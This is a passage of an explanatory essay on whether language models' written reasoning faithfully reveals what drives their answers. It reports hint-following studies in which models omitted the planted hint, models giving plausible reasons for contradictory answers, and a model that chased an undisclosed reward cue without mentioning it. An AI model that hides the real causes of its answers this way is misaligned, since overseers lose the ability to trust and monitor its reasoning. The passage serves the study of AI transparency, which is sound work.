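Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is another way for them to describe themselves. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this reasoning reveals an influence they had planted. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it.

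Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent, after a correction for answers that would have changed by chance. Reasoning that omitted the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to brevity. As with the stockings, the explanations gave plausible reasons for a choice that had another cause.

A model's written steps may affect its answer even when they omit the hint. The model reads each step before it writes the next, so its reasoning can be part of the cause, whereas shoppers explain a choice they have already made. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting mistakes, and found that how often the final answer changed varied widely between tasks. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. When METR repeated the hint experiments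 in 2025 with hints too complicated to use that way, the models nearly always wrote out how they had used them.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. Some models answered "yes" to both and gave plausible reasons each time. In the 2025 results, the rate of contradictory pairs ranged from 13 percent for GPT-4o mini to 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These figures are much lower than Chen's partly because they are percentages of all question pairs, while Chen counted only answers that a hint had changed.

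In a newer example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while a line of code in its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but a second network's written descriptions of its activations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions and added the difference to the model's activations, it gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random change to the activations. The experiment confirmed that the descriptions included a cause the model's answer had left out. However, the behavior was fragile, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through Anthropic's public service.
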